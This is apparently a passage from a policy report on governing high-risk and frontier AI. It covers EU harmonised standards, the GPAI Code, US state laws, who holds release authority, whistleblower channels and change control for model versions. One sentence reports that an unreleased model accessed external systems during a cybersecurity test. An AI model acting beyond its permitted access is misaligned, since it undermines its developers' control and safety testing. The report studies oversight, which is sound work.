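An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would show that an auditor had found a working management system within the scope the software's maker had chosen. That scope might exclude the team that builds the ranking software. Even if it included them, the auditor would have judged the company against the international standard and the company's own objectives, not the thirteen points of Article 17. The certificate also brings no presumption of conformity. European standards bodies have adopted ISO/IEC 42001, which is why BSI refers to it as BS EN ISO/IEC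 42001, but the presumption depends on citation in the Official Journal under the AI Act, which is a separate step from adoption.

According to BSI, a certified company can use a mapping between the Act's obligations and its existing management system to concentrate on the gaps. It would still have to show that the software itself meets Articles 9 to 15. Conformity with EN 18286 would not show this either, because that standard covers the provider's procedures.

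### Late standards and postponed rules

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee in June 2021. The Commission first asked them for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and issued an amended request in 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. CEN-CENELEC adopted the first standard three weeks before that date, and the Official Journal cited it more than two months after.

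To speed up their work, the standards bodies adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 that let some standards skip a separate final vote if the vote at the public comment stage was positive, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. Lawmakers still postponed the deadline. In the preamble to the 2026 regulation, the European Union says that standards, common specifications and alternative guidance were all late, as were the national authorities that would supervise the rules. It also argues that keeping the original date risked cost increases that the date could not justify.

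Lawmakers could have kept the date and let providers justify their own solutions. CEN-CENELEC's draft notes that essential requirements support conformity assessment "even in the absence of harmonized standards". Under that approach, though, a small software company would have had to pay consultants to guess what a standard might require a year later, and perhaps redo the work. But the delay means that job applicants ranked by high-risk software must wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protections. Unless lawmakers intervene again, the rules will apply in December 2027 and August 2028, even if some standards are still missing.

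Most of the set was still missing in the autumn of 2026. The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported it as the first harmonised standard for managing the quality of high-risk AI. The companion standard on risk management, prEN 18228 ("pr" marks a draft), was a working draft in October 2025, and CEN-CENELEC's announcement of EN 18286 still described risk management as an area for future standards. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), which covers logging (the automatic recording of what a system does), was still a draft in its Slovenian edition of July 2026. The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), was also still a draft.

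The 2026 regulation confirms another way to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements. If a high-risk AI system falls under that law and meets its conditions, the AI Act treats it as meeting the Article 15 cybersecurity requirements too. The first standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act was published on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

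A lack of standards can also affect who assesses a product. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. When the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may use this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Section 2 of the AI Act. EN 18286 alone is far from covering them all. Until the other standards are available, such a manufacturer would need an outside assessor, even if its own evidence is good.

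### Value judgements in technical committees

Standards committees are used to questions such as how much weight a ladder must bear. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, which raises partly political questions, such as how many more qualified women than men a recruitment tool may wrongly reject before the difference becomes unacceptable. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the Commission's request obliged two private organisations to make "broader discretionary choices", as well as technical ones, about how to design and use high-risk systems.

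In a January reply to critics, the European Commission (2025) accepted that putting fundamental rights into a product-safety law "might appear as a new challenge". But it said that far more rights experts take part in standards work for the AI Act than for other product-safety laws, and named ETUC, the European trade union confederation, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer group ANEC says it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

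The October 2025 draft suggests that taking part in the process does not guarantee influence over the result. It includes an annex on consulting people whom an AI system could harm, with advice on reaching disadvantaged groups and starting before design work begins. But the annex is only informative, and the clauses that refer to it say that the provider "should consider" consultation. The maker of the recruitment software could therefore conform without speaking to any job applicants. As with the 90% limit, the committee avoided making a value judgement by leaving it to the provider. Critics who fear that engineers will settle questions of rights may find this worse, because it lets the regulated company settle them.

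### Industry influence and closed meetings

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. According to the European Commission's reply to the inquiry, the group argued that AI standard-setting "remains heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents. The group had asked the Commission for some of this in May. In late August, the Commission replied that the responsible department held no documents showing who the experts worked for.

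The complaint relied on a 2016 judgment, *James Elliott Construction*, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. The group reasoned that if private committees write part of the law, they should follow the openness rules that apply to lawmaking. The Commission replied that standard-setting is a private activity that works by consensus, and that the Commission may not interfere with technical content as long as a standard satisfies the law and the proper procedure. It does monitor the work closely, with seven officials registered as non-voting observers on the AI committee, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. CEN and CENELEC must also report every six months on how they have included small companies and civil society.

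On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. She concluded that standards go through "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them, and that the Commission was working to involve civil society more. She also suggested ways for the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

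The decision is evidence against the charge that the Commission approves standards without looking at them. It is weaker evidence on whether large companies dominate the committee, because the Ombudsman was judging the Commission's conduct. Outsiders cannot settle that question either, because without a public list of affiliations they cannot count how many experts work for large companies.

Reform may come through a wider regulation on European standardisation, which the Commission proposed in October 2026 to replace the current one (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). Its aims include faster standards work and more representation for smaller companies, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

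### Paying to read the rules

The price of EN 18286 is minor for a provider preparing for an audit, but it may matter to a rejected job applicant who wants to know what the recruitment software's maker should have done. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case that the nonprofit Public.Resource.Org had helped to bring, that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards the Commission had refused to release. Standards bodies reply that sales help to pay for their work. That is a reason to find them other funding, but it does little to answer the argument that people should be able to read rules with legal effect. The paywall also makes audit evidence harder to check, because a reader who cannot see clause 8.4 cannot judge an audit report that says a company conforms to it.

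### Requirements ahead of the measurements

A standard can require a numerical limit even where experts disagree about what to measure. CEN-CENELEC's draft refers providers to a companion standard for testing accuracy and lists others for evaluating systems that process language or images, but all of these were unfinished when the draft came out. Until they are ready, two makers of recruitment software could both conform while measuring accuracy differently, so their published figures would not be comparable.

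The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working to fill the same gap. In 2025 it began a pilot scheme of "zero drafts", early texts that it prepares with public input and then passes to private standards bodies, which can develop them into voluntary standards. The first topics included how to document datasets and models, and how to test and evaluate AI systems. Such standards could gain some legal force through the state laws that require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. If a developer wrote in its framework that it tests its models according to a particular standard, these laws would require it to do so.

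The case for writing a standard before measurements improve is that a procedural standard doesn't depend on a particular test. The software maker must write down its method, its limit and its result now, and can switch to a better method later. An outside expert who gains access to the file can see exactly what the company measured and explain why it was the wrong thing to measure. The danger is that customers will take conformity with EN 18286 as a sign that the software ranks people fairly, when an auditor may have confirmed only that the company met a limit it set itself.

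## Assigning responsibility to named people

A limit on test scores protects people only if someone can hold back a model that exceeds it. An auditor therefore starts by finding out who decides on a release, who checks the evidence, and who can stop the release. The auditor then knows whose files to request and how far to rely on a signature. In the earlier example, the head of safety could approve safeguards for a model that failed the biosecurity test. If that person reports to the head of product and cannot refuse a launch, the approval shows little more than that they completed the form.

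The American state laws mostly let companies decide who is responsible for what. They require a framework to cover internal governance but don't prescribe roles. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois law do require each large developer to register three named contacts. The main contact receives official inquiries but could be a lawyer with no say over releases.

### Authority under the draft European standard

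CEN-CENELEC's draft of EN 18286 assigns responsibility first to top management, the people who direct the organisation at the highest level. They must provide the resources for the quality management system and ensure that other staff can perform their roles effectively. If two testers miss a deadline because they had nine releases to test, an auditor can trace the failure to the executives who set staffing levels. But when the quality management system covers only part of a company, "top management" means the head of that part, who may be unable to resist an order from the group's chief executive.

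Clause 5.3 requires top management to assign responsibility for keeping the quality system compliant with the standard and for reporting on its performance. The provider must also define who is responsible for each AI system in scope and who has authority to make decisions about it. An auditor can check for gaps by making a table of systems and decisions and looking for blank cells. For example, the maker of the applicant-ranking software might have an owner for the current version but none for an old version that a few customers still use.

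The draft requires one specific role to be accountable for overseeing risk management and approving risk controls. In the recruitment software, a control might be a rule that a person reviews every rejection. Whoever holds the role approves that rule and answers for it, which makes it harder for each department to assume that another one checked. Because the duty belongs to a role rather than a named person, the company also needs a record of who held the role on a given date. Clause 5.3 does not require the approver to be independent of the team that builds the system, so a head of product could approve the controls on their own product.

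The provider may outsource roles, but it remains responsible for the work. If it hires a laboratory to test its software for bias and the laboratory tests last year's version, the provider is responsible for the nonconformity. Someone on the provider's staff therefore needs enough skill and authority to reject the laboratory's report.

### Four responsibilities under the GPAI Code

Commitment 8 of the GPAI Code, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, addresses the independence problem more directly by dividing the management of systemic risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

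Oversight goes to a board committee or another suitable independent body, which watches how the executives manage the risk. Ownership goes to executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or product. They manage the risk day to day, lead the response to serious incidents and assign narrower duties to managers below them. Support and monitoring, which includes conducting risk assessments, goes to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer. Assurance, which means telling the board whether all these processes are adequate, might go to the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate.

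The Code presumes that a signatory with this arrangement, suitably scaled to its risks, has defined its responsibilities clearly enough. A signatory may organise itself differently, but the presumption then does not apply. Smaller companies can use a simpler version, for example by making one board member primarily responsible for oversight.

Giving ownership of a risk to the person who creates it makes sense because a head of research, for example, can change a training run, move staff or postpone a launch, and a risk officer usually can't. But the head of research also wants the launch to happen. If a model scores one point above the biosecurity threshold, that person may sincerely believe the test was too harsh and ask for a rerun. An executive who isn't responsible for the launch is better placed to ask why nobody reruns the tests that models narrowly pass. Under the Code's model arrangement,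 the monitoring executive must therefore not also be responsible for research, product development or other core business that may produce systemic risk.

This separation is limited because both executives may report to the same chief executive, and Commitment 8 does not give the monitoring executive the power to stop a release. A company could follow the arrangement while ignoring its risk officer's sound warnings, unless the board committee notices.

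The Code also requires a signatory's management bodies to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to people with these responsibilities. Computing power is easy to overlook, but thorough testing of a frontier model uses the same scarce chips that researchers want for training. If a monitoring team must ask the head of research for chips, it depends on the person it is supposed to check.

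### Telling real authority from a title

An organisation chart shows who holds a title, but to find out what that person can do, an auditor could start with the written delegation of authority. It might allow the head of safety to "halt any release" or only to "advise the chief executive". Budgets show what the safety team requested and what it received. Board minutes show whether the committee met before or after a launch and which papers it saw, though a line stating that directors "noted the presentation" proves little.

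Recorded objections are especially useful if the file also shows who answered them and how. If two years of records contain no objections, people probably objected only in conversation or had stopped bothering, though they may all have agreed. Signatories of the GPAI Code must keep track of key decisions about systemic risk so that they can show them to the AI Office, but they may wait for a request before compiling the records. An inspector should therefore check when each document was written.

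The most convincing evidence is a release that someone delayed or refused, because that costs the company money. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause shows that the company can stop work. To learn whether a safety officer can stop it, an auditor would need to know who ordered the pause and whether anyone senior opposed it. A company that has never delayed anything may have had safe models, so the cases to examine are those that came close to a threshold.

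Suppose the company in the earlier example finally tests the model it retrained for a pharmaceutical customer, and the score is slightly above the threshold. The head of product proposes to release the model with an extra filter, which the head of safety considers too weak. The company might divide the decision as follows.

| Role | Power | Record produced | Audit question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of product (ownership) | Proposes the release and its safeguards | Release request identifying the exact model file | Did the request disclose the failed test? |
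| Biosecurity lead | Runs the test and reports the score | Signed test report | Could anyone outside the team change the score or threshold? |
| Head of safety (monitoring) | Keeps the release gate closed | Written refusal with reasons | Have earlier refusals held? |
| Chief executive | Overrides the refusal | Override notice, copied to the board committee | Did the reasons answer the objection, or only mention the deadline? |
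| Board safety committee (oversight) | Suspends the override | Minutes and the papers it received | Did it meet before customers received the model? |
| Head of internal audit (assurance) | Inspects all these records | Report to the committee | Do the gate's logs match the paperwork? |

The dates matter as much as the signatures because they show whether the committee could have prevented the release. If the chief executive overrides the refusal on Friday and customers receive the model on Monday, a committee that meets on Thursday has no real chance to prevent it. From 2028, Illinois will require independent auditors to assess how each large developer designates and empowers its senior staff.

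### Internal reports as a check on official records

People who write official records sometimes have reasons to leave things out. If the head of safety gave in after an argument, the file may contain only an approval. A colleague who heard the argument can supply what is missing if there is somewhere safe to report it.

California and Illinois require large frontier developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Under the California Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, the company must give the person who reported a concern monthly updates on its investigation and response. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report. The process should produce a second set of dated documents, which an auditor can compare with board minutes from the same period. The auditor can then investigate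 differences, such as a skipped test that appears in a quarterly summary but not in the minutes.

Both states also bar frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the state's AI safety law. A large developer violates that law if it breaches its own framework, though in Illinois this applies only from 2028. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls such protections "a critical oversight mechanism".

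The Illinois General Assembly defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A biosecurity tester would qualify, but a salesperson who learns that the company skipped a test before a launch probably would not. General whistleblower laws partly fill this gap. Illinois amended its own to protect any employee who reports a violation of the AI law in good faith.

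| | California | Illinois | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific protection for AI safety staff | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | None |
| Anonymous internal channel | Required of large developers | Required of large developers | Not required |
| Updates on internal reports | Monthly to the reporter, quarterly to officers and directors | Same as California | No rule |
| Route to court | Special rules that favour the employee | General whistleblower law | General whistleblower law |

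The Illinois and California laws use nearly identical wording for the internal reporting channel, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents it as an Illinois improvement on California's approach. California's law gives employees more protection in court. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can also order temporary relief, which stays in force during an appeal, and award legal fees to an employee who wins. The Illinois AI law contains none of these rules and creates no private right to sue, so an employee would presumably rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's AI law has no whistleblower provisions, though it preserves rights under other laws.

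Even California's whistleblower protection leaves out some of the people most likely to see a problem. According to LawAI, it covers only employees whose contracts fall under California law, so a tester in a company's London office may not be covered. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An outside biologist hired to test a model could therefore find a serious flaw and have less protection than an employee who found the same one.

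### How Anthropic and OpenAI allocate these roles

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* concentrates responsibility in one post, the Responsible Scaling Officer. This officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, oversees the resources for carrying out the policy and interprets its wording. The officer and the chief executive together approve each Risk Report, the company's periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose.

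The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But they must explicitly approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those that other companies' models already pose. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026).

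The governance section of Anthropic's policy does not name the officer, say who can dismiss them or bar them from also running research. The procedure for Risk Reports does not specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, so the officer could have a veto or be closer to an adviser whom the chief executive can overrule. The officer also interprets the rules, approves decisions under them and receives complaints that someone has broken them. Anthropic reduces that conflict of interest by letting staff report to an executive outside the officer's chain of command, and by sending complaints about the officer to at least one board member. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports of possible noncompliance, including those the company could not substantiate.

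OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company designates as its framework under California law, assigns responsibility mainly to companies. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with that law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for the GPAI Code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. An auditor can't tell from these assignments who can stop a release. The document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of deployment governance.

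OpenAI (2025) describes its Safety Advisory Group as a cross-departmental body that evaluates risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to leadership. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit that oversees the company has more authority because it can require risk mitigations, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI. Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. An auditor would need the committee's minutes to learn whether it has ever insisted on a safeguard that management opposed, since OpenAI's framework cannot show this.

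Published roles can also go out of date quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The framework OpenAI published in May lists a Head of Preparedness among those who may propose changes to it. The reorganisation did not necessarily weaken oversight, since the same specialists may be running the same tests in another department. To check, an auditor would need a dated handover record for each duty, showing who took it on and whether that person also runs research or product development.

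## Managing changes to models and safety frameworks

Evidence about an AI model describes the version tested. When developers later retrain the model, connect it to new tools or rewrite its instructions, the old test results can become misleading. In the earlier example, the company retrained a model for a pharmaceutical customer and, to release it, relied on a biosecurity report that may have been accurate but covered only the parent model.

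Some of these changes do not alter the model's weights. Adding one line to the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins) could make the model answer laboratory questions more fully. If a company adds a tool for running code after testing a model, the model can do things that it could only describe during testing. In the GPAI Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues recognise that one model may have many versions with different fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), tools or safeguards.

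Few companies would repeat every test after correcting a spelling mistake in a system prompt, so a company needs a rule for deciding which changes require new evidence. It also needs a procedure that stops people from bypassing the rule.

### A change procedure, step by step

Suppose the company wants to give its model a tool that searches scientific papers. An engineer opens a change request that describes the tool, the reason for adding it and the test results it might affect.

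The company next gives the proposed version an identifier. An identifier for the weights alone would miss this change, so the identifier should cover the whole package: weights, system prompt, tools, filters and settings such as how much computing the model may use per answer. According to CEN-CENELEC's draft of EN 18286, without version identifiers a regulator could be examining an old version of a system with documents that describe a newer one.

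A risk reviewer then identifies which earlier conclusions depended on the model not having the tool. The biosecurity result is probably one of them. The reviewer can leave out a test that the tool probably doesn't affect, such as whether the model insults its users, if the file records why. The testers run the remaining tests with the tool switched on and compare the results with limits that the company set before it saw any scores.

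Someone who isn't responsible for the launch approves the result. A more junior approver can sign off on minor changes, but the company has to define "minor" in writing, or teams will tend to label every change minor when a deadline is near. The release gate then checks that the package going to customers has the same identifier as the approved one.

Many companies release a change to a small share of users first, so that faults affect fewer people. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper in a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, warns that the legal status of such trials is unclear. A regulator might treat a trial on live users as research or as deployment of the modified system. A cautious company would therefore finish its safety tests before the trial starts.

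After the release, the company updates its technical documents and customer instructions, and records the change in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. It also keeps the previous version ready in case it needs to roll back the change. Staff should rehearse rollbacks, because customers may already depend on the new tool and because restoring an old version also restores its faults. A developer that has published a model's weights for download can't roll them back, so it has reason to demand a wider safety margin before release.

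### When a change makes a new system

The AI Act's threshold for changes to high-risk systems is a "substantial modification", meaning a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. That assessment is the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

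The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment for a substantially modified system, even if only the current customer keeps using it. The Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. However, according to CERRE, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules does not require providers to repeat tests on aspects the modification doesn't affect.

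CERRE illustrates the definition with a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department then starts using the software to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. This is probably a substantial modification, since the software has a new purpose, new data and new functions.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. The department might retrain the software on the last twelve months of applications, which could slightly change its accuracy for different groups. It might lower the cut-off for the shortlist through a settings page the vendor provides. Or the vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. In each case the classification depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated, so a provider can reduce later work by defining that assessment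 broadly. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on how to classify such changes.

The retailer may also find itself with a provider's duties, because anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under the Act. The original provider must then give the new provider information and technical access. But CERRE finds no direct duty on the modifier to tell the original provider about the change. A vendor could therefore keep publishing test results that no longer describe the system a large customer is running.

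Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the new rules apply to a high-risk system released before they start only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor could therefore avoid the rules for years by not significantly changing an old product's design. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

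### Planning changes in advance

Some systems keep learning after release, and reassessing them after every adjustment would make them impractical to sell. Article 43(4) therefore exempts changes that the provider determined at the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation. The 2026 amendments did not change this provision.

The exemption mentions only systems that continue to learn, which the European Commission's recital describes as automatically adapting how they carry out their functions. Software that engineers retrain once a year may not fit that description. But the definition of substantial modification excludes any change the provider planned in the initial assessment, which could include yearly retraining. The passage on pre-determined changes in CEN-CENELEC's draft can also apply to "other situations" besides continuous learning.

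Medical devices provide a precedent. In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review a significant change to an authorised device. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The FDA's final guidance for AI-enabled devices (December 2024) recommends that a plan describe the modifications, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

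For example, the plan for a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans might let the manufacturer retrain it every three months on scans from new hospitals, provided it still finds at least 95% of bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. If a retrained version finds 94%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Using the program to find tumours as well would be a new use and would need a new submission.

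The FDA had already accepted such a plan in February 2020, for Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. So a regulator can approve a method of changing a product before anyone knows exactly what the changed product will be. Showing whether devices updated this way stay as safe as those the FDA reviews at each change would require data on their performance after the updates.

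Clause 9.3 of CEN-CENELEC's draft suggests nearly the same contents for a European plan. The provider can describe the expected changes in performance and write a step-by-step procedure with test methods and numerical limits for accepting the results. It can also assess the effect of one change on another and the cumulative impact of all the pre-determined changes.

The European version is weaker in two ways. First, most of the passage uses "can", so a provider could conform to the standard without doing any of this, though it would still need to document its plan if it wanted to use the exemption in Article 43(4). Second, the FDA examines a plan before the manufacturer relies on it, whereas providers assess their own systems under the AI Act for most of the listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, so the vendor of the ranking software would both write and approve the plan.

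The binding part of clause 9.3 requires the provider to control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones. For example, ranking software that learns from recruiters' clicks might start to favour one university. The provider must have procedures for noticing such changes, keep each system under recurrent review, and act if needed on any risk it had not documented and accepted at the last conformity assessment. Its technical documentation must cover every version of the product.

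A well-planned change to one AI system can still worsen another that depends on it. In a hospital example from CERRE, one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms after the operation. The first vendor follows a change plan to retrain its system on a larger group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The same score now means something different, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Neither vendor has necessarily made a substantial modification, and an auditor who examined each product separately could miss the problem.

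### Updating a Model Report under the GPAI Code

General-purpose models often have no fixed purpose to compare a change with. The GPAI Code instead uses the signatory's own argument, in its Model Report, that the risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, the signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this argument has been materially undermined.

Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

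- One of the conditions that the company said would defeat its argument has come about.
- The model's capabilities or behaviour have changed materially, for instance through more training, extra tools or more computing per answer.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
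- New findings suggest that the original tests were materially inaccurate, or much better tests now exist.

The last three can occur without any change to the model. A company that tracks only its own engineering changes would miss them, so the Code also requires monitoring after release and lighter tests at set points, which a company might define by time, amount of computing or number of users.

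If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that triggers an update, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before it makes the change available. If something else triggers the update, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish them. The AI Office gets access to the updated report within five business days of the company approving it internally.

A signatory must also send an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, even if no event has triggered one. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and tools have not changed since the last report, if the company will have a more capable model on the market within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model for every risk the company has identified.

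Each update includes a changelog with a version number, a date and an explanation of how and why the report changed. An inspector can compare the changelog with the company's internal list of releases. If the list shows a new tool in March and the changelog has no entry until June, the company needs to show that the tool didn't weaken its argument.

### What counts as "substantially modified" in the American laws

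The three state laws require a transparency report for both new and "substantially modified" frontier models. The Illinois law does not define the phrase "substantially modified", and California and New York also leave each large developer to say in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

One company could define a relevant change as "any change to the weights", and another as "a major increase in capability, as determined by our safety team". An outsider could check the first definition against release notes, but would find the second difficult to dispute even with full access to the company's files.

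Smaller frontier developers have even more discretion. They must also publish transparency reports, but only large developers must write a framework, so a smaller developer never has to define "substantial modification." Under Illinois law, large developers have the same discretion until 2028, when they must have a framework. In practice, a large developer will usually have defined the term already in its California framework.

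The Illinois General Assembly's text does require developers to add up small changes when deciding whether a model passes the threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. They must count the original training and all later fine-tuning or other material modifications. For example, a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train is below the threshold. If the developer then spends another 2 × 10²⁵ on further training, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

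### Three small changes that add up

Suppose that in 2028, when all of these rules apply, a large frontier developer has signed the GPAI Code and sells a recruitment tool built on its own model. Before the first release, the company sets two limits. The model must score below 20% on the biosecurity test, and the tool must put at least 90% of qualified applicants in the top half of its list.

To save time, the company also lets a change skip the full review if it moves the biosecurity score by no more than three points and the ranking score by no more than two, compared with the previous version. Over four months it fine-tunes the model on scientific papers and job descriptions, adds a tool for running code, and rewrites the system prompt to encourage more complete answers.

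| Version | Change | Biosecurity score (must be below 20%) | Qualified applicants in top half (must be at least 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | First release | 12% | 95% |
| 1.1 | Fine-tune | 15% | 93% |
| 1.2 | Code tool | 18% | 91% |
| 1.3 | New system prompt | 21% | 89% |

Every change qualifies for the shortcut, yet version 1.3 fails both limits. A company that checked the limits as well as the shortcut would catch the failure at the last step. But it might still miss the failure if three teams worked in parallel and each tested its own change on version 1.0. Each team would see about 15% and 93%, and nobody would test the combination before customers had it. The combined effect could also be worse than the sum of the separate effects, since a tool for running code may be more useful to a model that has learned more science.

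Whether the company needs new evidence for each change depends on the regime.

| Change | GPAI Code | AI Act rules for the recruitment tool | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Updated Model Report before release, if the change materially undermines the safety argument | New assessment if it affects compliance, unless the provider planned it in the first assessment | New transparency report if the company's definition covers it |
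| Code tool | Same test; the Code lists extra tools as an example | Same test; a new function is harder to present as planned | Same |
| System prompt | Same test; the Model Report must also contain the prompt | Same test; a prompt that unlocks new abilities could affect compliance | Same |

Under the GPAI Code, the company might reasonably say that its original argument still holds for version 1.1, because the biosecurity score is still five points below the limit. That is harder to say of version 1.2, whose margin is two points, down from eight in the original. The company can't release version 1.3 on the old argument and would have to add safeguards and assess the risk again.

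Only the ranking score matters for the recruitment tool. If the provider's first assessment included a plan for regular retraining with a 90% minimum, version 1.1 is a pre-determined change. The code tool is probably outside that plan, so the provider has to work out whether it affects compliance. Version 1.3 falls below 90%, so no plan with that minimum would cover it.

Under the state laws, which versions need a new transparency report could depend on how the company's framework defines a substantial modification. If it means any change to the weights, only version 1.1 needs a new report. If it means a five-point rise in the biosecurity score since the last report, version 1.2 is the first to need one, with a rise of six points. If it means a five-point rise since the previous version, none of the versions needs one.

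The simplest remedy is to compare every version with the last one that had a full assessment. With a total allowance of five points on the biosecurity score, the company would have to stop for a full review at version 1.2, before writing the new prompt. CERRE suggests a similar periodic check under the AI Act on whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification, though it warns of the extra work. The GPAI Code's six-month rule already partly serves this purpose for the most capable models.

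### Changing the safety framework itself

A company can also make a failed test irrelevant by changing its safety framework. The Illinois General Assembly's text, which closely resembles the other two states' laws, requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

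Companies need some freedom to amend their frameworks, since a threshold written for older models may be useless for newer ones. But the statute sets no standard for a good justification, and nobody has to approve the change. A developer can lawfully weaken a commitment if it explains the change, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally.

The 30 days also leave a period when the published framework is out of date. Suppose the company replaces "test any version with changed weights" with "test major new models" on 1 March, releases an untested version on 2 March and publishes the new framework on 30 March. For four weeks, anyone reading its website would think the old rule still applied. The company would say it followed the framework in force, while an attorney general might answer that the published one still bound it, or that leaving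 it online was misleading. An auditor should keep dated copies of every framework, check each release against the one that applied that day, and look closely at any rule that changed just before a difficult launch.

The GPAI Code is more demanding than the American rules. Signatories must assess their Framework at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think it is inadequate or that they are not following it. The assessment must cover any breaches of the Framework, the reasons for them, and plans to fix any problem that could recur (Samwald et al.). Signatories must include a changelog with each update and send the update to the AI Office within five business days of approval. But they may not have to publish these updates, so outside critics could learn more under the American rules.

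### Do these procedures delay urgent fixes?

The main objection to change control is that it can delay fixes for dangerous faults. If someone discovers that a certain phrase makes a model give weapons advice, waiting for a committee to approve a filter change may expose the public to more risk than changing the filter at once. CERRE similarly argues that too broad a definition of substantial modification under the AI Act would discourage providers from improving their systems.

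The rules leave developers some room to act quickly. A filter that blocks more weapons advice doesn't normally undermine the argument that a model is safe, so it wouldn't by itself require a new Model Report. The GPAI Code also lets companies reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. If the report isn't ready, a signatory can deliver it up to 15 business days after the release, provided that the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report with the main safety argument. The signatory must still complete any required risk assessment before the release. In the American states, a developer has to publish its transparency report by the time of release but doesn't need anyone's permission to release the model.

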